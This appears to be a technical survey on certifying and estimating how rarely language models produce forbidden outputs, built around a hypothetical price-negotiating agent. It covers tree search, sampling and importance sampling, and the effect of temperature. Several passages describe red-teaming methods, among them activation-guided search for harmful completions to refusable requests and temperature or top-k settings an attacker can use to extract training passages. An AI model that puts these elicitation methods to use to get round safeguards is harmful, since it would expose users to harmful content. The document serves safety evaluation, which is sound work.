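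Short replies with little variety are much easier to verify. When the task was to complete an email address in at most 16 tokens, 15 to 26 passes per prompt left at most 4.3% of the probability unresolved on average, and only 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Replying with only a price is more like this task than like writing code. But to save memory, the search in the email task discarded unlikely tokens with a total probability of about 0.15%. That is twice the seller's δ, so an engineer would need stricter settings.

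The search requires the model's next-token probabilities, so an operator can run it, but a buyer who sees only the seller's messages can't repeat it. Those probabilities also vary slightly between runs on the servers Wadhwa and colleagues used, so a tight limit would need an allowance for numerical error.

### Searching for a breach

Someone who wants to refute a promise can ignore most of the tree. Nazeri and colleagues search only for branches likely to contain harmful replies. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the same prompt, average the network's internal activations over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction that points towards harmful text. A node scores highly if it is probable and its activations lie close to that direction. The program repeatedly opens the highest-scoring node and adds its most probable children. It uses the second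 half of its budget to extend promising texts with their most likely next tokens.

A badly chosen direction wastes effort but can't make the lower bound wrong, because the program counts only the harmful replies it has found. Nazeri and colleagues tested the guided search on requests that the models should refuse, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per run. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply. At temperature 1, the guided search proved lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply from 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, for models that drew each token from their 10 or 20 likeliest. In one case, it found an opening token that was rare but consistently among the ten likeliest, and that led the model to comply.

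The highest of these bounds refutes a promise of at most one in ten million, but it can't support the seller's promise of at most 0.00077. For that prompt, sampling gave an upper limit of about 0.05, at 95% confidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 200 combinations of prompt and model, giving both the same budget. Their version proved that the violation probability was above 10% in 51 combinations, while BEAVER proved this in 92. BEAVER also proved that the probability was at most 10% in another 43.

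### Deciding what counts as an offer below 85

All these methods rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a text breaks the promise. The oracle was a chemistry program for molecules and a trained classifier for toxic language. It is simple for a seller that can only choose among four prices, but it is the weakest part of the proof when the seller writes free text.

An oracle that searches for numbers below 85 misses "eighty", "a fifth off 100" and "two for 160". It also flags "I can't go as low as 80", which keeps the promise. "You can have it for 80 if you order ten" might or might not be a breach. "Other customers have paid less than 85" is not an offer, but it gives the buyer a reason to keep bargaining. The parties have to agree on whether such cases are breaches before anyone can write the oracle.

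Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in every case whether code is secure. Their guarantees therefore hold only relative to the detector they use. The gap can be large:

$$P(\text{breach})\;\le\;P(\text{oracle flags the message})+P(\text{breach that the oracle misses}).$$

Exploring the tree bounds only the first term. If the seller writes "eighty" with probability 1% and the oracle doesn't recognise the word, the search can prove an excellent bound even though the seller breaks its promise in one message out of a hundred.

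A strict oracle can make the second term zero, for example by accepting only messages that consist of "I offer" and a whole number of at least 85. Harmless conversation then counts as a violation, so the bound is useful only for a seller that writes little besides offers. The parties could instead agree that only a number in a designated field is an offer. A stray "80" in the conversation would then not be binding, although a hint could still weaken the seller's position.

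The oracle also has to detect when a message has become a violation that no later text can undo. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, so the program can close a branch early and count its entire probability as harmful. In a toy model from Wadhwa and colleagues that writes computer commands, closing branches at the first forbidden command raises the proved probability of a violation from 9% to 17% and saves three of the eight forward passes. The seller's oracle has to wait until a number is complete, because closing the branch at "80" would count "800" as a breach.

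### From one prompt to a conversation

Small changes to a prompt can change the result. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their test sentence with near-synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male terms than "contestant" and "jock". In a negotiation, the buyer chooses the words, and each new message becomes part of the prompt for the next offer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages of 20 tokens. The product bound requires a δ that holds after every history, and there are too many histories to build a tree for each.

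Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have the same problem within a single turn. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each prompt and bounded the answer that followed each one. With one model, 7 of 10 prompts about toxic language were risky after some chains and acceptable after others, so a bound on the answer after one chain does not hold for the prompt as a whole. A tree that included the chains would be far deeper.

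In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study the worst-case probability that every turn of a conversation stays safe when the other side adapts to the replies. If each turn is safe with probability 95%, multiplying the per-turn probabilities guarantees only 60% over ten turns. They get a stronger guarantee by grouping similar states of the conversation and bounding the risk within and between groups. In one worked example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%.

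Another of Liu and colleagues' improvements is doubtful. It replaces the worst-case probability of staying safe in one turn with the probability of staying safe while also keeping most of the safety margin. This helps only if the second probability is larger, which is impossible when both are exact, because the second event is a special case of the first. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to the other side's messages, up to five characters in the main tests, so it doesn't cover a buyer who rephrases a request. Liu and colleagues also estimate some of the guarantee's inputs by sampling.

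Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do get a bound that holds for every prompt, by adding a filter to the model. A second, smaller language model, the guide, learns only from acceptable text and never sees the prompt. The main model proposes a reply y of N tokens, and the filter accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2<sup>kN</sup> times the guide's probability, G(y). After T rejections the system declines to answer. Whatever the prompt x,

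$$P(y\mid x)\;\le\;T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

Changing the prompt can't raise the right-hand side of the bound, because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input. But the bound applies to each reply separately, so a million forbidden replies, each with a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup>, could together have a probability of up to 0.1%. Emde and colleagues consider the sum over all forbidden replies intractable, because the set is exponentially large and hard to describe precisely, so they work with a finite sample of it.

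If offers follow a short fixed format, it may be feasible to bound the sum. Suppose every offer is five tokens long, k is 2 and T is 1. Adding the bound over all forbidden offers shows that, after any history, the probability of a forbidden offer is at most 1,024 times the total probability the guide gives to F. Because the guide has no prompt, an engineer could bound that total with a single tree. To meet a limit of 0.00077, the engineer would have to use the tree to prove that the guide writes a forbidden offer with probability at most 7.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. This target is demanding, but the guide can be small, and the filter would still pass every permitted offer to which the guide gives a probability of at least 0.1%.

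## What can be established by sampling instead of proof?

A tester can check a seller's promise without analysing the seller's weights, by running the seller many times and counting the forbidden offers. This works for models far too large for a verifier and for text that no tree search could cover, but it gives only a confidence bound or an estimate. Before drawing samples, the tester should check whether the network has already computed the answer.

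### When one forward pass is enough

If the forbidden event is a single action, one forward pass gives its exact probability at a given input, apart from rounding. The tester drew 1,000 offers at one input, saw no offer of 80 and concluded that the risk there was at most 0.0053. Running the network once would have given the true figure, which is at most 0.00077.

The same is true of the agent with 100 states, which has a risk of 10<sup>-6</sup> in 99 of them and 10<sup>-2</sup> in the last. Running one forward pass per state is certain to expose the bad state, but drawing one action per state has only about a 1% chance of producing a violation.

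Sampling is useful when there are too many inputs to run through the network, or when the model can write a forbidden string in too many ways to enumerate. Exact probabilities still help in these cases. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a language model's text contains a certain token. They have the model write a text and record the probability it gives the token at each position until the token first appears. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over many texts, converges to the chance that the token appears. Texts without the token also contribute to the average. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the estimated standard error was 0.74% of the probability, even for the rarest events reported.

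A tester could do the same for the seller by simulating 1,000 negotiations of twenty offers each. In each negotiation, the tester adds up the exact probability of an 80 at each offer, stopping at the first breach or the end. Every total lies between 0 and 20δ, or 0.0154. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded independent values is likely to stray. Here it shows, with 95% confidence, that the true violation probability is at most the observed average plus 0.0006. Counting breaches in the same negotiations could never give an upper limit below 0.003. Both results hold only for buyers who behave like the simulated one.

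### Counting clean samples

A buyer who sees only the seller's messages has no access to its probabilities and has to count failures. Suppose n independent draws contain x failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the failure probability $u$ at which a result this good, or better, would have a probability of exactly α:

$$\sum_{j\le x}\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\,u^{j}(1-u)^{n-j}=\alpha.$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. If there are no failures, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes $(1-u)^n=0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, the upper limit is about 3/n.

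| Upper limit to certify | Clean samples needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.00077 | 3,900 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3 million |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion |

Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides α equally between a lower and an upper limit. With no failures, the upper limit is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence and 5.3/n at 99%. The tester's 0.0053 came from the 99% limit.

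Each failure raises the upper limit, which at 95% confidence is about 4.7/n after one failure and 17/n after ten. An agent can also fail the test when its true risk is below the limit. If its risk is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no failures. For a 95% chance, its risk has to be about a sixtieth of the limit.

The tester must fix the number of draws in advance and report every run. An agent whose risk is exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so a tester who repeats failed tests without reporting them has a 64% chance of a pass within twenty attempts.

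The interval applies to independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the tester always uses the same prompt, the limit applies to that prompt. If the tester picks prompts at random from a collection, it applies to the average over the collection. Neither limit covers a counterpart who chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent has 100 states, one of them bad, and a tester runs it 3,900 times, each time in a random state, to certify a limit of 0.00077. The agent passes about two times in three. The certificate is correct, but it covers the agent's average risk, not its risk in the bad state.

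### What a small sample misses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing with a single greedy answer misses. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models into complying. They took one greedy answer to each request, then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A trained classifier graded all the answers.

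| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. The probability of harm on any one draw could still be as low as one in several thousand.

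At such low rates, the classifier's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that always refused. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the classifier is more accurate than that, at least on this model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers make errors and might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned model.

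### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and most of them reveal nothing. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the forbidden event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Write p(y) for the probability of reply y under the model being tested, q(y) for its probability under the proposal, and h(y) for a function that is 1 if the reply is forbidden and 0 otherwise. With n replies drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

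$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the reply's weight. Suppose the seller writes a particular forbidden reply with probability 10<sup>-6</sup> and the proposal writes it with probability 0.1. Each occurrence has a weight of 10<sup>-5</sup>. About 100 of 1,000 draws from the proposal will be this reply, so the estimate will be about 100 × 10<sup>-5</sup>/1,000 = 10<sup>-6</sup>. A thousand draws from the seller would almost certainly not include the reply.

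If the proposal can produce every forbidden reply that the model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs equals the true probability. An ideal proposal would produce only forbidden replies, in the same proportions as the model does. Every run would then give the true probability, but building this proposal requires already knowing that probability.

Angell and colleagues use altered versions of the tested model that give harmful answers more readily but otherwise stay close to it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10<sup>-4</sup>. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful answer.

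The counts used to check these estimates were imprecise. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues print the upper end as 1.8 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, which must be a misprint because it is below the observed rate.) Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities far below 10<sup>-4</sup>, although some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup>.

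### Why an unbiased estimate can be far too low

Suppose the seller can break its promise by writing either "80", with probability 10<sup>-6</sup>, or "a fifth off 100", with probability 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. The total probability of a broken promise is then 10<sup>-5</sup>. The proposal produces "80" half the time but produces "a fifth off 100" with a probability of only 10<sup>-5</sup>. A tester draws 1,000 replies from the proposal.

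- In 99% of runs, "a fifth off 100" never appears. The estimate is then about 10<sup>-6</sup>, ten times too low.
- In the remaining 1%, it usually appears once, with a weight of 0.9. That single reply raises the estimate to about 0.0009, or 90 times the true value.

The estimates average to exactly the right value over all runs, but almost every run underestimates the probability of a breach. The usual warning sign, a wide spread among the observed weights, is absent because every observed breach is the same reply with the same weight.

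Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse as replies get longer, because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the model gives each token a probability 1.1 times the proposal's, the weight of a 100-token reply is nearly 14,000.

One method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The tests covered 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In one group of events, a rare token appeared in a 50-token text, with probabilities between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-7</sup>. To get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, the method needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including the training of the copy, it used about 950 times less computation.

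Training isn't worthwhile for common events. For an event with a probability of 0.0026, the method took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The savings were also smaller for events that can happen in many ways. When a text had to contain three given words in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. An offer below 85 in free text is probably closer to this case than to a single rare token.

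Yang and colleagues point out that the weights observed in importance sampling can't certify coverage of paths that nobody has observed. A forbidden reply that the proposal writes with probability 3/n is absent from all n draws 5% of the time. If its weight is W, the model writes it with probability 3W/n, so without further knowledge no upper limit below 3W/n can have 95% confidence. In ordinary sampling W is 1, so the corresponding limit is 3/n. To certify an upper limit below 3/n with the same number of draws, an engineer would again have to prove something about every forbidden reply, namely that the proposal makes it more likely than the model does.

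Nazeri and colleagues make the general objection that these methods, unlike a tree search, give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

### Rare inputs under greedy decoding

The greedy seller that offers 80 only when a message contains one odd phrase poses a different sampling problem, because all the randomness is in the input. Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this problem for language models as low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a given token has the highest logit when the input tokens are drawn independently from a known distribution.

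They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>, using only 65,536 model runs per estimate. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

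Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token and reweight those inputs. Two others use activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the rare event. The better of these records the network's internal activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

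Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the better extrapolation method. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is promising, because searching for inputs that produce the output can fail completely. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but anyone could estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. A tester would have the same difficulty triggering a seller's forbidden offer if it depended on a secret password, though a buyer who knows the password could trigger it.

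### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. The concession seller from the Markov chain example shows how it works. It starts at level 1, rises with probability 0.1 in each round and otherwise falls, breaks its promise at level 6 and closes the deal at level 0. To reach level 6 it must first pass through every level in between, so

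$$P(\text{breach})=\prod_{i=1}^{5}P(\text{reach level } i+1 \text{ before level } 0\mid \text{now at level } i).$$

The five factors are 0.100, 0.110, 0.111, 0.111 and 0.111, and their product is 1.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. A tester can estimate each factor by starting 1,000 simulations at one level and counting how many reach the next. These 5,000 short runs estimate the breach probability with a standard error of about 20%. Simulating whole negotiations from the start would take about 1.7 million runs for the same precision.

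In this example the level is the seller's entire state, so the tester can restart a simulation exactly where an earlier one left off. Most systems have no obvious levels. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, build them from the logits. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the rare event occurs when the score reaches zero. Their method starts with a population of activations and sets a threshold based on their scores. It discards the activations that score below the threshold, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below it. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps.

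Working with activations avoids the search through discrete text, but the program draws them from a distribution fitted to real activations, so it may wrongly count some that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to text. It keeps a population of unfinished replies, each with a weight. The model extends every reply, then the program sorts the replies into bins and draws a new population from each bin, choosing replies in proportion to their weights. The bins determine where the computation goes but don't change the expected value of the probability estimate. The method doesn't require changing the model, but a run can still miss an important path.

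Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to random prompts under greedy decoding. Their program sees only the model's replies, so a buyer could run it. They studied extremely long and repetitive replies in ten open-weight models, and extremely long ones in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. A second language model defines the random prompts by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens, and the resulting probabilities varied considerably with the choice of this model. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities should be used for controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A seller's figure of this kind would apply to artificial prompts, not to the messages that buyers send.

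### Erring high or low

An estimate of how often a seller breaks its promise can have very different consequences depending on whether it is ten times too low or ten times too high. A buyer who relies on the low estimate may face far more broken promises than expected, while the high estimate may lead an operator to withdraw a good seller.

The loss function that Wu and Hilton use to score estimates penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. It is p/q - ln(p/q) - 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjust each method's output with a fitted curve before scoring it. But fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

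Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and the ranking depended on the setting. When the loss penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events.

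A buyer might prefer activation extrapolation, even though it is less accurate, because it tends to overestimate. But a tendency to overestimate across many tokens doesn't ensure that the estimate for one particular forbidden offer is high enough. The benchmark is also imprecise at its lowest probabilities. An event with a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

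### Forecasting a whole deployment

An operator with millions of customers can't test as many messages as those customers will send. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of an attack that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds after a million attempts in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries, and use this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

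Angell and colleagues make similar predictions from their importance-sampling estimates. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n random queries has a higher risk is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one message in 1,000 gives the seller a risk above 1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of including at least one such message.

To test their predictions, they had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. They estimated the risk of every version, and the estimates for 30% of the versions reliably predicted the highest risks among the rest. However, they split the versions at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than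 predicting that of new requests.

The estimated risk can also vary widely between wordings of the same request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst of the 25 others. Finding no harmful answers in a test of the original wording would have given almost no information about the request across all its wordings.

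*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the errors of the forecast by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the highest failure scores in the test. The forecast usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake, but it can underestimate risk if the test misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate. For example, a test of 50 randomly chosen states of the agent with 100 states misses the bad one half the time. All the measured risks are then 10<sup>-6</sup>, and they give no evidence of a state with a risk of 10<sup>-2</sup>.

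The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. This substantially reduced forecast errors in two small experiments, one with a language model playing a password game and one in a simple grid world.

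## How does temperature change the guarantee?

It is easy to compute how temperature affects the seller's bound, because the proved limits on the logits don't depend on temperature. The worst-case logits are also the same at every temperature: -4 for the offer of 80, and 3, 1 and 0 for the others. Dividing them by the temperature T before applying softmax gives the following bounds.

| Temperature | Bound for one offer, rounded up | Bound for 100 offers | Offers until the bound reaches 50% |
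|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.008% | about 850,000 |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 7.4% | about 900 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 85% | 37 |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scaled logits, which roughly squares a small probability. Doubling the temperature changes a small probability to roughly its square root. If an operator raises the temperature from 1 to 2 to make the seller less predictable, the certificate for 100 offers becomes useless, even though the weights haven't changed.

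### When cooling makes a breach more likely

Lowering the temperature helps this seller because 80 has the lowest logit. It doesn't always help. With β for 1/T, the logarithm of an action's probability is

$$\log p_T(a)=\beta z_a-\log\sum_b \exp(\beta z_b).$$

As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, the derivative of the last term with respect to β is the average logit, with each logit weighted by its action's current probability. Call this average $\mu_T$. Converting from β back to T gives

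$$\frac{d\,p_T(a)}{dT}=\frac{p_T(a)\,(\mu_T-z_a)}{T^2},$$

a formula that *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) also derives, for attention weights. Raising the temperature therefore raises an action's probability exactly when its logit is below the current average. The same rule gives the total probability of a forbidden set with several actions, if the set's own weighted average logit takes the place of $z_a$.

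The weighted average is close to the top logit at very low temperatures and falls towards the unweighted average as the temperature rises. The top action's logit is always above the weighted average, so raising the temperature always makes that action less likely. An action whose logit is at or below the unweighted average always becomes more likely. Any other action first gains probability and then loses it.

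In the seller's worst case, the plain average of the scores is 0. The probability-weighted average is never lower than the plain one, so the score for 80, which is -4, is always below it. The bound on the probability of choosing 80 therefore rises steadily with temperature, towards one in four. Since the bound is 0.00077 at temperature 1, the operator can make the stronger claim that 0.00077 holds at every temperature up to 1.

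A badly trained seller might rank 80 second. If the logits are 3 for 100, 2 for 80, and 0 for both 110 and 120, the probability of sampling 80 peaks at a temperature of about 2.16, where the probability-weighted average logit is 2.

| Temperature | Probability of an 80 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 25.1% |
| 2.16 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 26.7% |

Lowering this seller's temperature from 10 to 2.16 makes a breach slightly more likely. With a large vocabulary, the effect is stronger and occurs at ordinary temperatures. For example, a forbidden token might have a logit 1 below that of the best permitted token and 10 above that of each of 50,000 others. At temperature 2, the 50,000 unlikely tokens together take almost all the probability, leaving the forbidden one with 0.3%. Its probability rises to 17% at temperature 1 and peaks at 22% at 0.84. With further cooling,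 it doesn't drop below 1% until the temperature is near 0.2.

If the forbidden action has the highest logit, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. For example, if the logits for actions 80 and 100 are swapped in the badly trained seller, the probability of choosing 80 is 68% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1.

Cooling can also lower the average risk over all inputs while raising the risk at the worst input. Suppose a seller chooses between prices of 80 and 100 and sees 100 equally common inputs. At 99 of them, the logit of 80 is 3 below that of 100, and at the last it is 1 above. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average probability of choosing 80 from 5.4% to 1.1%, but raises the probability at the last input from 73% to 88%.

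### A ceiling at every temperature

Temperature never changes how the actions rank by probability, so an action's rank limits its probability at any temperature. If an action ranks r-th, at least r - 1 others are at least as likely. Since the probabilities add up to 1, its probability can't exceed 1/r.

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, use this to study whether an attacker can make a language model reproduce a protected passage from its training data. Their attacker chooses the temperature and can also have the system discard all but the k likeliest tokens before each draw. By keeping exactly r tokens and heating them until they are almost equally likely, the attacker can bring the r-th token as close to 1/r as desired. (The proof in the appendix lets the temperature go to zero, which must be a slip, since that would give all the probability to the first token.)

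The limit for a passage of several tokens is the product of the limits for each token. If the tokens rank 1st, 4th, 2nd and 10th, each given the ones before it, the chance of the whole passage is at most 1 in 80 per attempt. The best settings differed from one passage to another in experiments, so a test at any single setting can underestimate what an attacker who controls the settings could do.

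The ceiling is of little use to the seller, because the offer of 80 always ranks fourth and its probability is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 25% at any temperature. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 0.00077 by rank alone would require at least 1,298 likelier actions. A single forbidden token could rank that low in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But the ceilings of several forbidden tokens add up, and a buyer who chooses the messages can look for a history after which one of those tokens ranks much higher.

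### Carrying a certificate to another temperature

A proved logit margin m carries over directly, because the engineer only has to put the new T into the per-step bound of |F|exp(-m/T). The formula for the required margin can also be turned round to give the highest temperature at which a proved margin is enough:

$$T\;\le\;\frac{m}{\ln(|F|H/\varepsilon)}.$$

With the seller's margin of 7 and a tolerated risk of 1% over the whole horizon, the limits are as follows.

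| Offers covered | Highest temperature, rounded down |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

A certificate that states only a probability carries over much less well. Mattei and Loureiro note that temperature scaling needs only the probabilities at temperature 1, because raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by their sum gives the same result as scaling the logits. When T is above 1, each of these powers is at least as large as the original probability, so their sum is at least 1. The new probability of a forbidden action is therefore at most its old one to the power 1/T. The total over the forbidden set is largest when its actions share δ equally, which gives

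$$P_T(F)\;\le\;|F|^{\,1-1/T}\,\delta^{1/T}.$$

At temperature 2 this is $\sqrt{|F|\,\delta}$. A bound of one in a million at temperature 1 weakens as follows.

| New temperature | One forbidden token | A thousand forbidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 1.5 | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 0.03 |

Nobody can tighten these bounds much without more information, because the true value almost reaches the bound when one permitted token has nearly all the remaining probability. A buyer who knows only the seller's figure of 0.00077 can deduce a bound of 2.8% at temperature 2, compared with 1.9% from the logits.

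A bound on the probability of a forbidden action can also fail when the temperature is lowered. If a forbidden token has probability 0.001 at temperature 1 and 50,000 permitted tokens share the rest equally, the forbidden token is the most likely one. Its probability rises to 4.8% at temperature 0.5, and greedy decoding picks it every time. A bound δ can rule this out on its own only if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of actions, because the most likely action always has probability at least 1/K. Real models seldom spread probability so evenly, but a proof that relies only on δ has to allow for it.

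A commitment has to name its temperature, or a range of temperatures, and should say who can change the setting. Liu, Evans and Xiong list the interfaces for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 among those that let users set parameters such as temperature, and the one for GPT-5 as an exception. An operator who rents a model through an adjustable interface can alter the seller's risk by changing one number in a request. If the buyer can set that number, the bound has to hold at the worst temperature the interface accepts. If the operator publishes the proved logit margin as well as the probability, the other party avoids most of these difficulties.

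### Replies of several tokens

In a language model, temperature acts on each token separately. Scaling the distribution over whole replies would require summing over every possible reply, and there are too many to do this. Token-by-token scaling can have the opposite of the intended effect on the reply as a whole.

Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that generates two binary digits. The first is a 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is almost a fair coin toss, but after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the first digit more likely to be a 1, and so makes the less predictable case more common. Over some range of temperatures, this makes the output more varied. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much this matters in real language models.

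A promise can fail in a similar way when the temperature is lowered. Suppose a forbidden reply has five tokens, and at each step the reply's next token has probability 0.3, three other tokens have 0.2 each, and one has 0.1. The whole reply has a probability of 0.24% at temperature 1. Because each of its tokens is the most likely at its step, that probability rises to 1.1% at temperature 0.5 and 19% at 0.2, and greedy decoding always produces the reply. A tree search at temperature 1 could find all the reply's tokens and prove that its probability is small, but the operator could still make it the seller's standard answer by lowering the temperature.

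### What happens in trained models

Spieker and colleagues repeated their analysis of the manufacturing planner at five temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Their soundness theorem holds at any fixed temperature, but each temperature requires recomputing the probabilities in the tree. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the parts, the share of test parts with a proved 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan stayed at 97% or more up to temperature 1.0. It dropped sharply at 1.3, and they set 1.0 as the limit of the certified safe range.

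Raising the temperature moves more of the probability onto tokens below the tree's 0.5% cutoff, where nothing counts as proved, so the drop doesn't show that the plans became disordered. The limit at 1.0 may depend partly on the search settings. Lowering the temperature helped the version trained on only 1% of the parts, whose proved share rose from zero at temperature 1.0 to 78.9% at 0.5.

The same version shows that the lowest temperature isn't always best. Greedy decoding produced the reference plan for 47% of the parts. Spieker and colleagues calculated from the probabilities in the tree that ten draws would include that plan for 56% of the parts at temperature 0.5, but for only 20% at temperature 1.0.

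Nazeri and colleagues also varied the temperature in their guided search for harmful replies. Both experiments below used the same small Llama model, which sampled each token from the ten most likely. The numbers are proved lower bounds on the probability of a harmful reply.

| Temperature | Request for the ingredients of an explosive | Request for ways to rob a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.76 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 5.75 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
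| 0.4 | 2.29 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 1.34 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 0.6 | 7.77 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 5.44 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| 0.8 | 5.95 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 9.23 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 1.0 | 4.25 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1.81 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |

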